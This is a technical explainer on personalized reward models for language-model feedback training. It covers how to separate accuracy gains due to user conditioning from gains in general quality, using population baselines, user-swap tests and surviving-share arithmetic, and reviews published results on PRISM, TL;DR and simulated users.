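# Control baselines for personalized reward models: separating gains that depend on the user from gains in general quality

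## How personalized reward models work and why their accuracy can rise for other reasons

A reward model scores responses, giving higher scores to those people prefer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a reward model on human judgements and then adjust a language model until its responses score well. An ordinary reward model gives a response the same score for every user, while a personalized one also uses information about the user to try to predict which response that person will prefer. When a personalized model predicts more accurately than its baseline, some of the improvement may come from the information about the user and some from changes that would have helped with any user, such as more training on similar conversations. Researchers use control baselines, which are comparison models and tests, to separate these two sources of improvement.

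### Comparisons, scores and accuracy

The raw data are pairwise comparisons: a person sees a prompt x and two responses, a and b, and picks one. To get from picks to scores, researchers use the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952 in which the probability of a pick depends only on the difference between two scores:

P(a preferred to b | x) = σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

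Here r is the score, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. If response a scores 1 point higher, its chance is about 73%, and if it scores 2 points higher, about 88%. Training adjusts r to make the choices in the data as probable as possible. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) point out in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* that the absolute level of the scores means nothing, because scores of 100 and 50 fit a comparison exactly as well as scores of 50 and 0.

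A population model learns from the pooled comparisons of all users and gives a response the same score for every user. It assumes that the probability of preferring response a to response b is the same for everyone, which Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024) call preference uniformity in *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*. They show that if several people have judged the same pair, the fitted probability for a is the fraction who chose a, so the model favors the majority's choice. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove a related result for many alternatives. The pooled model ranks each response by its average probability of beating the others, which is a voting rule called the Borda count. They give the example of a chatbot for college applicants, most of whom are well off and would rather not read about Pell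 Grants, which are US government aid for low-income students. The chatbot learns to mention the grants less to everyone, including the students who need them.

Pairwise accuracy is the share of held-out comparisons (ones kept out of training) in which the model scores the preferred response higher. Guessing gets 50%. A population model, which gives everyone the same scores, has a ceiling. If 70 out of 100 people prefer response a to response b, it can be right about at most 70 of them, and only a model that knows something about the user can do better on that pair. But a population model below its ceiling can still improve by predicting more accurately what most people like. A rise in accuracy alone therefore doesn't show whether a model got better at predicting individual users' preferences or general ones.

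### Ways of telling the model who the user is

User conditioning is whatever information the model receives about who the user is. Li and colleagues learn a vector for each user, which is the sum of an embedding shared by all users and an offset specific to that user. A new user gets only the shared embedding.

Another family of methods gives each response several scores and weights them differently for each user. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) uses a shared "reward basis" to produce B scores per response and gives each user B non-negative weights that sum to one. The user's own score is the weighted sum. For a new user, only the weights need fitting, which takes few comparisons. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) uses the same construction without those limits on the weights, and chooses each new user's questions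 so that 10 to 20 answers are enough.

Poddar and colleagues treat the user's taste as a latent variable, meaning one that the data don't record directly. An encoder network maps a few of the user's past comparisons to a probability distribution over vectors, and the reward model takes a sample from that distribution as an extra input.

Another approach leaves the model's weights unchanged and puts information about the user in the prompt. A language model acting as judge can read the user's earlier comparisons or a written persona before it predicts the user's next comparison. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to guess the reasons for a user's past choices, keeps the reasoning that best predicts the user's other choices, and turns it into a written description of the user.

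### The shared part and the per-user part

However the information gets in, the resulting score can be written as a sum:

r_u(x, y) = r(x, y) + d_u(x, y)

The term r is the same for every user, while the per-user term d_u differs between users. Defining r as the average of the scores over all users makes the split unique, and the d_u then average to zero. This works even for a neural network with no component that corresponds to either term. Some models have the split built in. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) starts from the weighted-basis design and writes each user's weights as a population term plus a personal deviation, which can then be set to zero.

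Only d_u can be personalization. An improvement in r may be welcome, but it would serve a complete stranger just as well.

The predicted preference between two responses depends on the difference in r plus the difference in d_u, and pairwise accuracy depends only on the sign of that sum. Suppose the shared part favours a by 1.2. If a user's personal term favours b by 0.5, the model still predicts a, and the prediction changes only if the personal term favours b by more than 1.2. A model can therefore give different people different scores and have exactly the same accuracy as its shared part alone. When the per-user term is fitted to a dozen noisy comparisons per person, it can also reverse correct predictions as easily as wrong ones.

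### The datasets

Testing any of this requires data that record who made each judgement. Few datasets do, and PRISM is the usual choice. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) covers 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, who held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models in late 2023. Each participant first filled in a survey on demographics and values. It included what *PRISM-X* (2026), a later study using the same data, describes as a "constitution" of two to five sentences on how an AI should behave. Participants then opened about six conversations each. Up to four models answered the opening message, and the participant rated every answer on a slider that recorded 1 to 100. The highest-rated model then continued the conversation alone, offering two answers per turn. Researchers turn the ratings into comparisons by pairing the answers within a turn. Ryan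 and colleagues drop pairs whose ratings differ by less than ten points.

PRISM's participants wrote their own prompts, so the prompts contain some information about them. Kirk and colleagues found that women and non-binary participants raised gender and LGBTQ+ issues more often than men did, that older people talked more about elections and travel, and that Americans asked about abortion more than people from any other region. This information is limited, since in 84% of the clusters of similar prompts, the people who wrote them were at least as demographically mixed as a random draw would be. Still, a population model takes the prompt as input, so this information can affect the shared score r(x, y) without any user conditioning. Conversely, a per-user term fitted to someone who mostly discusses religion may have learned what makes a good answer about religion rather than what that person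 prefers.

A second limitation of PRISM is that usually only one person judged each prompt, which makes it hard to see directly how much people disagree about the same pair. Community Alignment, the dataset introduced in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), includes 2,582 prompts that at least ten people each judged. It contains 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. Annotators chose among four responses. The researchers specified some of the opening prompts, and the annotators wrote others themselves. The median annotator supplied 67 comparisons, versus 19 in PRISM.

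The responses differ too. Zhang and colleagues had found that 21 leading models answer everyday prompts with much the same values, so they asked a single model to write several responses at once that represent diverse values. They tested the effect on PRISM's prompts, with an AI judge picking whichever response better fitted a given value, such as a traditional outlook. Models fine-tuned on PRISM's original responses barely moved towards the value, beating their unmodified versions only about half the time. Models fine-tuned on the deliberately varied responses won around 70 to 90% of the time. In the formula above, if two responses are alike in everything that users disagree about, the difference in d_u is close to zero however much the users' tastes differ. A failure to find personalization in PRISM may therefore be partly due to the similarity of the responses its participants chose between.

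LaMP is a benchmark of classification and writing tasks in which each user comes with a history. It contains no preference comparisons, so results on it bear on reward models only by analogy. *Understanding the Role of User Profile* (2024) defines the history as the user's past inputs together with the outputs the user wrote or approved. A model might have to write a headline in one journalist's style, predict the rating a customer will give a product, or sort a news article into one of 15 categories given a journalist's earlier work (the task *Matryoshka Pilot* (2024) lists as LaMP-2N). Histories average from about 16 tweets to more than 180 product reviews, depending on the task, according to *Self-supervised User Profile Generation for Personalization* (2026). *Optimization Methods for Personalizing Large Language Models through Retrieval Augmentation* (2024) divides each user's data by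 date, so that the model predicts later items from earlier ones. The model's output is compared with what the user did and scored by accuracy, rating error or word overlap.

### What else changes along with the user information

A personalized model seldom differs from its baseline in user conditioning alone. At least five other differences can raise its accuracy.

**Training on in-domain comparisons.** A personalized model has often trained on thousands of conversations like those it is tested on, while a general-purpose judge has trained on none. Ryan and colleagues tested Llama 3.3 70B as a judge on a filtered version of PRISM, giving it the prompt and two responses but no information about the user. It picked the preferred response 54.35% of the time. They then fine-tuned the same model as an ordinary reward model on the dataset's comparisons, still without user information, and accuracy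 rose to 63.50%. None of this nine-point gain comes from knowing the user, though the extra training data may not account for all of it, because the judge reasons in words while the fine-tuned model outputs a number.

A personalized reward model may be more accurate partly because it has more parameters than its baseline. In Bose and colleagues' comparison, LoRe and the baseline start from the same embedding of a prompt and response, a list of 4,096 numbers. The baseline maps this embedding to one score, using 4,096 weights. LoRe maps it to B scores, so with B = 8 it has 32,768 shared weights, plus eight more for each user. How much the extra shared weights help is less obvious than their number suggests, because the maps are linear. For any fixed set of user weights, the eight scores combine into one weighted sum of the 4,096 numbers, which the baseline could also represent. The extra weights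 can still change which solution training finds and how easily the model memorizes training data. Bose and colleagues also describe versions that replace the linear map with a small neural network, which would make the shared part more expressive than a linear baseline.

A reward model can score higher because it is better regularized, meaning that penalties and stopping rules keep it from memorizing its training data. Eldagla and colleagues fitted LoRe and their own model to the same Community Alignment comparisons, with the same information about the users. LoRe reached 99.5% accuracy on its training pairs but 61% on held-out pairs. Their model, with penalties tuned on separate validation data, reached 72.5% on training pairs and 67% on held-out pairs. The six-point held-out gap, which they attribute to regularization, is as large as many gains that a paper might credit to personalization.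 Poor regularization can also hide a real personal signal and make personalization look less useful than it is.

The personalized model and its baseline can also differ in how much training they get. Poddar and colleagues found that their encoder needed at least one full pass through the data, and for larger datasets they repeated each labelled comparison four or eight times with different samples of the user's history. A baseline trained for one pass over the unrepeated data would use each label a quarter or an eighth as often.

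A user's past comparisons give a judge information about that user, but they are also solved examples of the task, so they may help as general demonstrations. With Llama 3.3 as judge on PRISM, Ryan and colleagues found that adding such examples raised accuracy from 54.35% to 57.76%, while a written persona alone left it at 53.84%. Llama 3.3 showed the same pattern on comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors judge anonymous chatbots, though a smaller Llama model gained more there from personas than from examples. The examples came from the right user, so their benefit could still be personal, but the personas give some reason for doubt. A second language model checked whether each persona matched what its user had said they wanted from an AI, and it found a match for 56% of the personas written by the 70-billion-parameter model. The rate was still 46 to 47% when Ryan and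 colleagues paired personas with random users, so much of what the personas contain would apparently suit almost anyone.

Eldagla and colleagues found a formatting error in the data preparation code released with LoRe. The code stored the preferred response as plain text and the rejected one as a list, so the rejected response reached the model wrapped in brackets and quotation marks. A model could identify the preferred response by the absence of this added punctuation, in both the training and held-out data. After Eldagla and colleagues formatted both responses identically, held-out accuracy fell from about 98% to about 59%, level with the pretrained reward model that LoRe builds on. LoRe's developers told them privately that the bug had affected the accuracies in the original paper.

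## How to compute the share of a gain that is due to the user

To find out which of these changes produced a published gain, researchers need three accuracies besides the two being compared, all measured on the same held-out comparisons. The table lists all five, with numbers invented to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Symbol | Model | Invented accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| R | The baseline in the published comparison | 60.0% |
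| P | A population model with the same training comparisons and as many trainable parameters as A | 65.0% |
| G | The same model with the user's demographic group as an extra input | 65.5% |
| A | The personalized model with the right user's conditioning | 66.5% |
| S | The personalized model, unchanged, with another user's conditioning | 63.0% |

A paper that compared A with R would report a gain of 6.5 points. With P and G, a researcher can break that gain into steps:

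A − R = (P − R) + (G − P) + (A − G)

This holds for any numbers because P and G cancel out. In the example, 5.0 of the 6.5 points (77%) come from pooled training, which needs no information about who made each judgement. Another 0.5 points (8%) come from the user's demographic group, and 1.0 points (15%) from the individual.

Three quantities summarize the result:

Utility gap = A − P

Swap gap = A − S

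Surviving share = (A − P) / (A − R)

The utility gap is the gain from adding user conditioning to a good model that lacks it. Here it is 1.5 points, the sum of the group and individual steps. The surviving share is the fraction of the reported gain that remains once the baseline has had the same training. Here it is 1.5 / 6.5, or 23%. The swap gap is the accuracy the model loses when it receives the identifier, vector or history of another user, the donor. Here it is 3.5 points, more than twice the utility gap. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use the same two contrasts to audit recommender systems in *Is Personalized Modality Weighting Actually Personalized?*, and call the swap gap an identifiability gap.

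*When Personalization Harms Performance* (Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun, 2022) applies an earlier version of the utility gap and swap gap to groups. It sets two conditions for a model that uses attributes such as age and sex. Each group's predictions should be at least as accurate as those of a generic model trained without the attributes (no negative utility gap), and at least as accurate as those the group would get by reporting itself as another group (no negative swap gap). In a model that screens 1,152 people for sleep apnea, adding age group and sex lowered the overall error from 20.4% to 19.4%, but raised it from 19.3% to 21.9% for women over 60 and from 23.9% to 26.7% for men under 30. These are errors on the training data, but the same effects appeared on test data. Some users may therefore be worse off with personalization even when the average utility gap is positive.

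### The choice of population model

The utility gap and the surviving share depend on how well P is tuned. If the researchers in the example had tuned P badly and it had reached only 63.0%, the same personalized model would have had a utility gap of 3.5 points and a surviving share of 54%.

*A general framework for inference on algorithm-agnostic variable importance* (Williamson, Gilbert and colleagues, 2020) gives the theoretical version of the rule. It defines the importance of an input as the accuracy of the best possible predictor given every input, minus the accuracy of the best possible predictor given every input except that one. This importance can't be negative, because a predictor that is given the input doesn't have to use it. It is also a property of the data, regardless of the algorithm used.

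Real models only approximate these two ideal predictors, so a measured utility gap can be negative, for example when the per-user term has fitted noise. A negative gap shows that this model used the user information poorly, but a better model might still benefit from it.

### Why a swap gap overstates the benefit

Swapping users doesn't require training a second model, but the swap gap is usually larger than the benefit of personalization, even for a model that never makes a mistake.

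Take a question with two possible answers, where a fraction m of users (at least one half) hold the majority view. The best population model predicts the majority view and has an accuracy of m. A perfect personalized model has an accuracy of 1. Now give that model a randomly chosen donor. It predicts the donor's view, which is correct whenever donor and user agree. They both hold the majority view with probability m², and both hold the minority view with probability (1 − m)². So:

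P = m, A = 1, S = m² + (1 − m)²

Utility gap = 1 − m

Swap gap = 1 − m² − (1 − m)² = 2m(1 − m)

The swap gap is 2m times the utility gap, where m is the share of users who hold the majority view. If m = 0.8 and there are 100 users, the population model is right about 80 of them and the perfect personalized model is right about all 100. After the swap, 64 of the 80 majority users and 4 of the 20 minority users get a donor who shares their view, so the personalized model is right about 68 users. The utility gap is 1.00 − 0.80 = 0.20, and the swap gap is 1.00 − 0.68 = 0.32.

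The two gaps differ because a swap replaces the user's own view with someone else's instead of only removing it. In the example, 16 majority users get a wrong prediction that the population model would have got right, while only 4 minority users gain. The two gaps are equal when users split evenly, and the swap gap approaches twice the utility gap as users approach unanimity. On a test set with many questions, the overall ratio of the swap gap to the utility gap is between 1 and 2, and the most divided questions carry the most weight. For example, if half the questions have m = 0.5 and half have m = 0.9, the utility gap is 0.30 and the swap gap is 0.34.

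For models that predict a number and are scored by squared error, the factor is exactly two. Gregorutti, Michel and Saint-Pierre (2013) prove this in *Correlation and variable importance in random forests* for permutation importance, the rise in error from shuffling one input's values. If the outcome is a sum of separate contributions from each input, an input's importance is twice the variance of its contribution. If the inputs are also independent, the best prediction without one of them uses its average contribution, which adds error equal to that variance. Shuffling instead replaces the input's value with an unrelated one, which adds twice as much error because the difference between two independent draws has twice the variance of a single draw. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) show in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* that the factor of two also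 holds without the additive form, as long as the model predicts perfectly.

With imperfect models, the swap gap still splits into two parts:

A − S = (A − P) + (P − S)

The second part is the harm done by the wrong user's information, which accounts for 2.0 of the 3.5 points in the invented example. Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues (2026), in *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic*, measured both parts for a language model that sorts news articles into categories with the help of a user's earlier articles. Swapping in a random user's history lowered accuracy by 10.1 points, but the model with the right history was only 2.3 points more accurate than one trained without histories. The other 78% of the swap gap was the drop from having no history to having the wrong one.

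P − S should rarely be negative. A random donor provides no information about the user, so the swapped model is in effect a population model that predicts one random person's taste for everybody. On average, it can't beat the best population model. If S exceeds P, either P is weaker than it should be or the result is due to chance.

Eldagla and colleagues report one such case, in a test with artificial users designed to have conflicting tastes. A model fitted to the whole population scored 52.2% and the users' own models scored 91.1%, a utility gap of 38.9 points. The swap gap was smaller, at 33.4 points, because the population model was so close to guessing that a donor's model did slightly better. These figures come from one split of the data. Over four random seeds the swap gap averaged 40 points, so the donors in that split may have been unusually similar to the users. Eldagla and colleagues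 describe the swap gap as the accuracy gain from personalization, though they also test the model with the per-user terms set to zero.

A swap can also reduce accuracy by giving the model strange inputs. Hooker and Mentch (2019) point out in *Please Stop Permuting Features* that shuffling only one input creates combinations that never occur in the training data. For example, if a model uses both sex and pregnancy status, shuffling makes it predict outcomes for pregnant men. They simulated data with ten inputs of known importance, two of them strongly correlated. Shuffling made random forests and neural networks appear to rely on the correlated pair more than they should, while linear models ranked every input correctly.

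A similar problem can arise with preference data such as PRISM, where a user's history and next prompt are often about related subjects. After a swap, a reward model may get a question about religion with a history about travel, and its mistakes may come more from the odd combination than from losing the user's preferences. Hooker and Mentch recommend removing the input and retraining the model, which here means training P.

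### Reading the two gaps together

Each gap can be positive or absent, where absent means negative or too small to tell from zero. That gives four combinations.

When both gaps are positive, user conditioning improves on the population model, and the improvement depends on having the right user's information. Successful personalization should produce this pattern, and the utility gap measures the benefit. The two gaps don't identify which part of the information helps, because a random donor usually differs from the user in topics as well as in preferences.

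A positive swap gap without a utility gap means that the model's predictions depend on the user but are no more accurate than a population model's. An ordinary, moderately accurate model can produce this pattern. In the earlier example, where users split 80 to 20 on a question, a personalized model that identifies each user's view correctly 80% of the time is as accurate as the population model, so the utility gap is zero. With a random donor, the model is right in two cases: it identifies the donor's view correctly and the donor agrees with the user (0.80 × 0.68), or it gets the donor's view wrong and the donor disagrees with the user (0.20 × 0.32). Its accuracy is then 61%, so the swap gap is 19 points even though personalization has brought no benefit. If the model identified views correctly only 70% of the time, it would be 10 points less accurate than the population model and still have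 a swap gap of about 13 points.

If there is a positive utility gap but no swap gap, the comparison with P was probably unfair. The personalized model beats P even with histories from random donors, and used that way it is itself a population model, so a better population model than P is possible. The advantage may come from extra parameters or longer training, or from histories that work as general examples of the task. If the researchers instead chose donors who resemble the user, the model may have adapted to a type of person without distinguishing individuals within it, because a similar donor's history does contain information about the user's likely tastes.

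If neither gap appears, the test provides no evidence of personalization. The users may hardly differ in their preferences between these responses, or the model may have failed to learn how they differ. To check whether the test could have detected a difference, researchers can add an artificial preference specific to certain users (a planted preference) and see whether the gaps grow.

### Limits of the surviving share

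Utility gaps are often small compared with the noise in measuring them. Suppose A and P make different predictions on 200 of 1,000 held-out comparisons. The standard error of the utility gap is then about 1.4 points, and the 95% confidence interval around the invented gap of 1.5 points runs from −1.3 to 4.3. With 8,000 comparisons and the same rate of disagreement, it would run from 0.5 to 2.5. Both intervals are too narrow, because comparisons made by the same user aren't independent.

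The utility gap compares two separately trained models, so it includes noise from training. When Romanova and colleagues repeated a training run with the same settings and random seed, accuracy changed from 74.5% to 73.5%.

Dividing by A − R makes the share less reliable when the original gain was small. *Ratios* (2007), a guide to confidence limits, explains that if a denominator isn't significantly different from zero, the confidence limits for the ratio are unbounded. A surviving share of 23% therefore means little if the original gain isn't significantly different from zero.

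The share can also fall outside the range from 0 to 100%. If P had reached 67.0% in the example, the share would have been −8%. If R were 60%, P 59% and A 61%, it would be 200%. Medical researchers have the same difficulty with the "proportion mediated", the part of an effect that passes through an intermediate variable. *Mediation analysis methods used in observational research*, a review of published studies, reports that this proportion is unstable in samples of fewer than 500 people and can look large when the underlying effects are too small to matter. A surviving share of 80% could likewise describe a gain of half a point, so readers also need the gaps in points.

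The size of each part depends on the order of the steps. The example adds pooled training first and user information second. Suppose the baseline R scored 62.5% with user information but without the pooled training. User information would then account for 2.5 points instead of 1.5, and pooled training for 4.0 instead of 5.0. This could happen if a user's past comparisons also work as general examples of the task, which help an untrained judge more than a trained model.

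*Axiomatic characterization of pointwise Shapley decompositions* (2023) notes that there is no theoretical reason to prefer one order over another. A common solution is the Shapley value, which averages over all orders and would give 2.0 points to user information and 4.5 to training. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026) applies the Shapley value to forecasting models and shows that the parts still add up to the whole difference.

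Averaging can hide a disagreement, though. *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?* (Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues, 2026) examines intensive-care patients with moderately raised heart rates, among whom the death rate was 3.5 percentage points higher for men than for women. It splits this difference into a part explained by the patients' condition on admission and an unexplained remainder. Condition on admission added 2.1 points to the difference when women were the reference group but subtracted 0.7 points when men were, although the second figure was not significantly different from zero. The paper recommends reporting both versions.

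Adding user information last makes practical sense for judging personalization, because a developer who has the pooled comparisons can train on them anyway and needs to know how much user information adds after that. The division between group and individual is harder to defend, because it depends on which is added first. A long history may reveal most of what a demographic label would, so the label could add 0.5 points if it comes before the history and nothing if it comes after.

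The surviving share is also not a causal decomposition, which would require each step to change only one thing. The step from R to P often changes the training data, the tuning and the input format together. The step from P to A adds a history that contains the user's preferences along with their usual topics, language and writing style, any of which might help the model predict. Romanova and colleagues caution that their comparisons with a no-history model do not identify what share of the effect is caused by user identity.

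## What published personalized reward models were compared with

Most papers on personalized reward models include a population model among their baselines, so readers can usually calculate a utility gap from the published accuracies. These gaps range from 37 points with simulated users to below zero on PRISM. The papers often highlight a different number, such as the gain over the best earlier personalized model or over a separate model for each user.

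### Gains with simulated users

Poddar and colleagues compared variational preference learning (VPL), their 2024 latent-variable method, with a Bradley–Terry population model trained on the same comparisons. They used simulated users with conflicting tastes. Later papers still use VPL as a baseline.

In the simplest dataset in the VPL paper, two users rank four kinds of pet, agreeing on the best and the worst but not on the order of the middle two. On the full dataset, the population model was right 94.9% of the time and VPL 100%. On only the pairs the users disagree about, the population model fell to 63.3% and VPL stayed at 100%. The accuracy gap grew from 5 points to 37 because the pairs the users agree on were removed, though the users were the same.

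Their larger datasets start from UltraFeedback, which scores responses on attributes such as helpfulness and honesty. Poddar and colleagues turned each attribute into a user who always prefers the response that scores higher on it, then removed the pairs on which all users agreed or were undecided. With two users, a population model can match only one user's preference on any remaining pair, so it can't do much better than guessing. The population model scored 49.8% and VPL scored 74.8%. With four users, some of whom agree on some pairs, the scores were 53.5% and 61.5%, which narrowed the gap from 25 points to 8.

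VPL has an encoder that the population model lacks, but this hardly matters with two opposed users, because a population model can't exceed 50% however much capacity it has. The 25 points therefore come from user conditioning. They show that VPL can learn a strong personal signal, but not how strong that signal is in real people's choices.

Shenfeld and colleagues also compared their method, PReF, with a single reward model trained on all users' comparisons. In their first dataset, each of the 84 simulated users has two traits drawn from seven pairs of opposites, such as liking concise or verbose answers. Their second dataset takes its prompts and responses from PRISM, but its judgements also come from simulated users. PReF needs several people's judgements of the same pair of responses, so they had a language model play different users and supply 50 judgements per prompt.

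With fewer than ten answers from a new user, PReF beat the single model by 10 to 15% in AUC on both datasets. AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher probability to a random case where the answer is yes than to a random case where it is no. A separate model for each user did badly with so few answers and needed about 25 times as much data to match PReF.

PReF's best-known result comes from 28 volunteers. Each made 15 choices, which PReF used to learn their tastes, and then 15 more between a response from GPT-4o and a version of that response adapted to those tastes. The volunteers chose the adapted version 67% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval from 57 to 77%. But they never saw a version adapted to the average volunteer's tastes, or to somebody else's, so the 67% may include choices of adaptations that most people would like.

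### Why opposed users make the gap larger

The arithmetic of the previous section extends to users who sometimes contradict themselves. On a question with two possible views, m is again the majority's share of users. Let a be the probability that the personalized model identifies a user's view correctly, and q the probability that a user's recorded choice matches that view. If the errors are independent, the accuracies are:

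Personalized model: aq + (1 − a)(1 − q)

Population model: mq + (1 − m)(1 − q)

Utility gap = (a − m)(2q − 1)

Both factors are large for simulated users with opposed tastes, who split evenly (m = 0.5) and never contradict themselves (q = 1). A model that identifies their views 90% of the time then gains 40 points. If people instead split 80 to 20 and their choices match their views 90% of the time, the same model gains 0.1 × 0.8, or 8 points. If, in addition, only half the test pairs divide people, it gains 4 points.

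Simulation probably also raises *a*, because a user built from two traits is easy to recognize from a few answers, especially when the responses differ in exactly those traits by design.

*When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared eight methods on three datasets with very different amounts of disagreement. P-SOUPS has simulated personas with opposite tastes in expertise, informativeness and style. In Personal-LLM, eight existing reward models stand in for users. TL;DR has human judgements of summaries of Reddit posts, and the comparison used those from the five annotators who had made the most. The learned user vector of Li and colleagues, described earlier, was the best method on all three datasets. The accuracies in the table come from the largest training sets.

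| | P-SOUPS | Personal-LLM | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 6 personas | 8 reward models | 5 people |
| Pairs with any disagreement | 100% | 87% | 49% |
| Pairs where at least 30% dissent | 98% | 16% | 27% |
| Range across users of agreement with the majority vote | 51–59% | 33–93% | 81–87% |
| Population model | 49% | 74% | 64% |
| One model per user | 80% | 86% | 62% |
| Best personalized model | 86% | 88% | 68% |
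| Gain over population model | 37 points | 14 points | 4 points |
| Gain over one model per user | 6 points | 2 points | 6 points |

Dong and colleagues highlight an improvement of "up to 6%", which corresponds to the last row. That row measures the value of sharing data between users, since a separate model for each person is already trained on that person's judgements. The row above it is more relevant to personalization, and its value varies about ninefold between datasets.

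The share of divided pairs doesn't fully explain that variation. TL;DR has more strongly divided pairs than Personal-LLM but a smaller gain. The gain is larger in Personal-LLM because the same few users are repeatedly in the minority. Dong and colleagues' results for individual users show that three of the eight account for more than three quarters of the total improvement. One of these three agrees with the majority only 33% of the time. The population model predicted this user's choices correctly 35% of the time, the personalized model 57%, and a model trained on this user alone 71%.

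The 4-point gain on TL;DR is the only one measured on people's preferences, and it is hard to interpret. A population model that always predicted the majority's choice would be right 81 to 87% of the time, depending on the annotator. Dong and colleagues' population model got 64%, a point less than an off-the-shelf reward model that they didn't train on TL;DR. Their personalized model got 68%, which is also far below what is possible without knowing the user, so the entire gain could come from better predicting what most annotators like. People are also less consistent than simulated users, and Dong and colleagues doubt that human consistency exceeds 0.9.

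A reward model may not use information about who the user is. Dong and colleagues also trained a model in the same way as the population model, but with a user identifier at the start of the prompt. It scored 50% on P-SOUPS, where there was most to gain.

### Gains on real people's choices

The formatting error described earlier affected LoRe's original accuracies, so an independent rerun is a better guide. In *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025) trained LoRe, PReF, VPL, PAL and a population model on the same data, with the same underlying language model. PAL describes each user by a position relative to a few shared prototypes. They then adapted each personalized model to new users with some of those users' choices and tested it on the rest.

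On PRISM, the population model scored highest, with 64.5% over all the new users' test comparisons, against 62.7% for PReF, 62.5% for PAL, 60.3% for VPL and 56.5% for LoRe. A variant of LoRe that alternates between fitting the shared scores and the user weights reached 60.3%. The paper's main text gives higher figures, such as 77.9% for the population model, because those figures use only one test comparison per user.

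The result depends heavily on which population model is used. Rezk and colleagues trained a second one that averages its score over every token of the response, whereas the first takes its score from the last token. The second model reached 59.2%. If they had compared the same personalized models with only this one, PReF and PAL would have shown gains of more than 3 points, and VPL and the LoRe variant gains of about 1 point.

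Personalization did better on Rezk and colleagues' version of TL;DR, in which they describe users' preferences as binary and stylistic. LoRe scored 82.6% and PAL 87.0%, compared with 73.7% for the population model, but VPL and PReF scored lower than the population model. The models had about 2,100 comparisons from each training user and 100 from each new user, compared with 22 and 15 in PRISM. Rezk and colleagues attribute the conflict with earlier papers to released code that doesn't reproduce the published results, missing population baselines, and datasets that can't be compared. Their own implementations may also have flaws. For instance, they changed PReF's architecture and initialization so that it could score one response at a time.

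SynthesizeMe writes a persona from a user's past choices. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested it alongside their own model, P-GenRM, on filtered versions of Chatbot Arena and PRISM. P-GenRM is a language model that reads a user's past comparisons and any stated preferences. It writes a description of the user, derives weighted criteria for the question at hand and scores each response against them.

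| Data and size of Llama 3.1 | Judge without user information | Population model | Reward model with SynthesizeMe | P-GenRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, 8B | 56.37% | 67.21% | 69.78% | 72.68% |
| Chatbot Arena, 70B | 57.02% | 71.12% | 72.05% | 73.42% |
| PRISM, 8B | 52.04% | 63.27% | 62.84% | 65.32% |
| PRISM, 70B | 54.02% | 63.44% | 63.74% | 66.21% |

The reward model with SynthesizeMe scores 10 to 15 points higher than the untrained judge. When it is compared with the population model instead, the difference is 2.6 and 0.9 points on Chatbot Arena, where the standard errors are about 2 points, and −0.4 and 0.3 points on PRISM. The share of the gain over the untrained judge that remains is therefore 19% in the best of the four cases and about zero on PRISM. VPL, PAL and a third personalized method, GPO, all scored below 60% in the same tests, so the population model beat them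 in every case.

P-GenRM's headline result is an average improvement of 2.31% over the best earlier results. It scores between 2.1 and 5.5 points higher than the population model, which is 14 to 34% of its gain over the untrained judge. That range is a generous estimate of the share that depends on the user, because P-GenRM differs from the population model in much besides user conditioning. It reasons in words before scoring, which it first learned from examples written by OpenAI's o3, and it then went through reinforcement learning and a further stage on hard cases. Zhang and colleagues removed these stages one at a time but didn't put a model without user information through all of them. After only the first stage, the 8B model scored 66.8% on Chatbot Arena and 57.1% on PRISM, below the population model on both, although it read the same user histories. The later stages added 6 to 8 points,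 and it is unknown how many of those a model without user information would have gained from the same training.

The paper also reports a gain of 3 points from averaging repeated scorings of the same responses, 16 based on the user's own history and 8 on the histories of similar users. Averaging reduces noise in any judge that reasons in words, so a baseline without user information should average the same number of scorings.

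One row of the P-GenRM results approximates a user swap. The 8B model reached 73.6% on Chatbot Arena and 65.8% on PRISM when it averaged eight scorings from the user's own history, and 66.9% and 57.7% when all eight came from similar users. The swap gap on PRISM is about 8 points, while the gain over the population model is 2.5. The histories clearly affect the scores, but most of the PRISM gap comes from the wrong history lowering accuracy, as in the previous section's example.

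*P-Check* (Seo and Lee, 2026) trains a generator that turns a user's history into a checklist for each new judgement, with more weight on criteria that separate the responses the user chose from those the user rejected. Seo and Lee report that the checklists make reward predictions more accurate and improve the text a model generates for the user. A good checklist could help a judge whoever the user is, so the most informative baseline is a generator trained in the same way to write checklists from the question alone.

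The next table sets out what the main comparisons controlled for. "Gain" is in percentage points of accuracy unless it says otherwise.

| Method and users | Gain | Measured against | Same training comparisons? | Capacity matched? | User swap? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VPL, simulated | 5 to 37 | Population model | Yes | No, VPL adds an encoder | No |
| PReF, simulated | 10–15% in AUC | Population model | Yes, plus a few answers from each new user | Nearly, PReF adds output weights | No |
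| PReF, 28 volunteers | 67% win rate | GPT-4o's own responses | No | No | No |
| LoRe on TL;DR, Rezk and colleagues | 8.9 | Population model | Yes | Nearly, LoRe adds weights | No |
| LoRe on PRISM, same rerun | −8.0 | Population model | Yes | Nearly, LoRe adds weights | No |
| SynthesizeMe, real users | −0.4 to 2.6 | Population model | Yes | Same base model | Not for accuracy |
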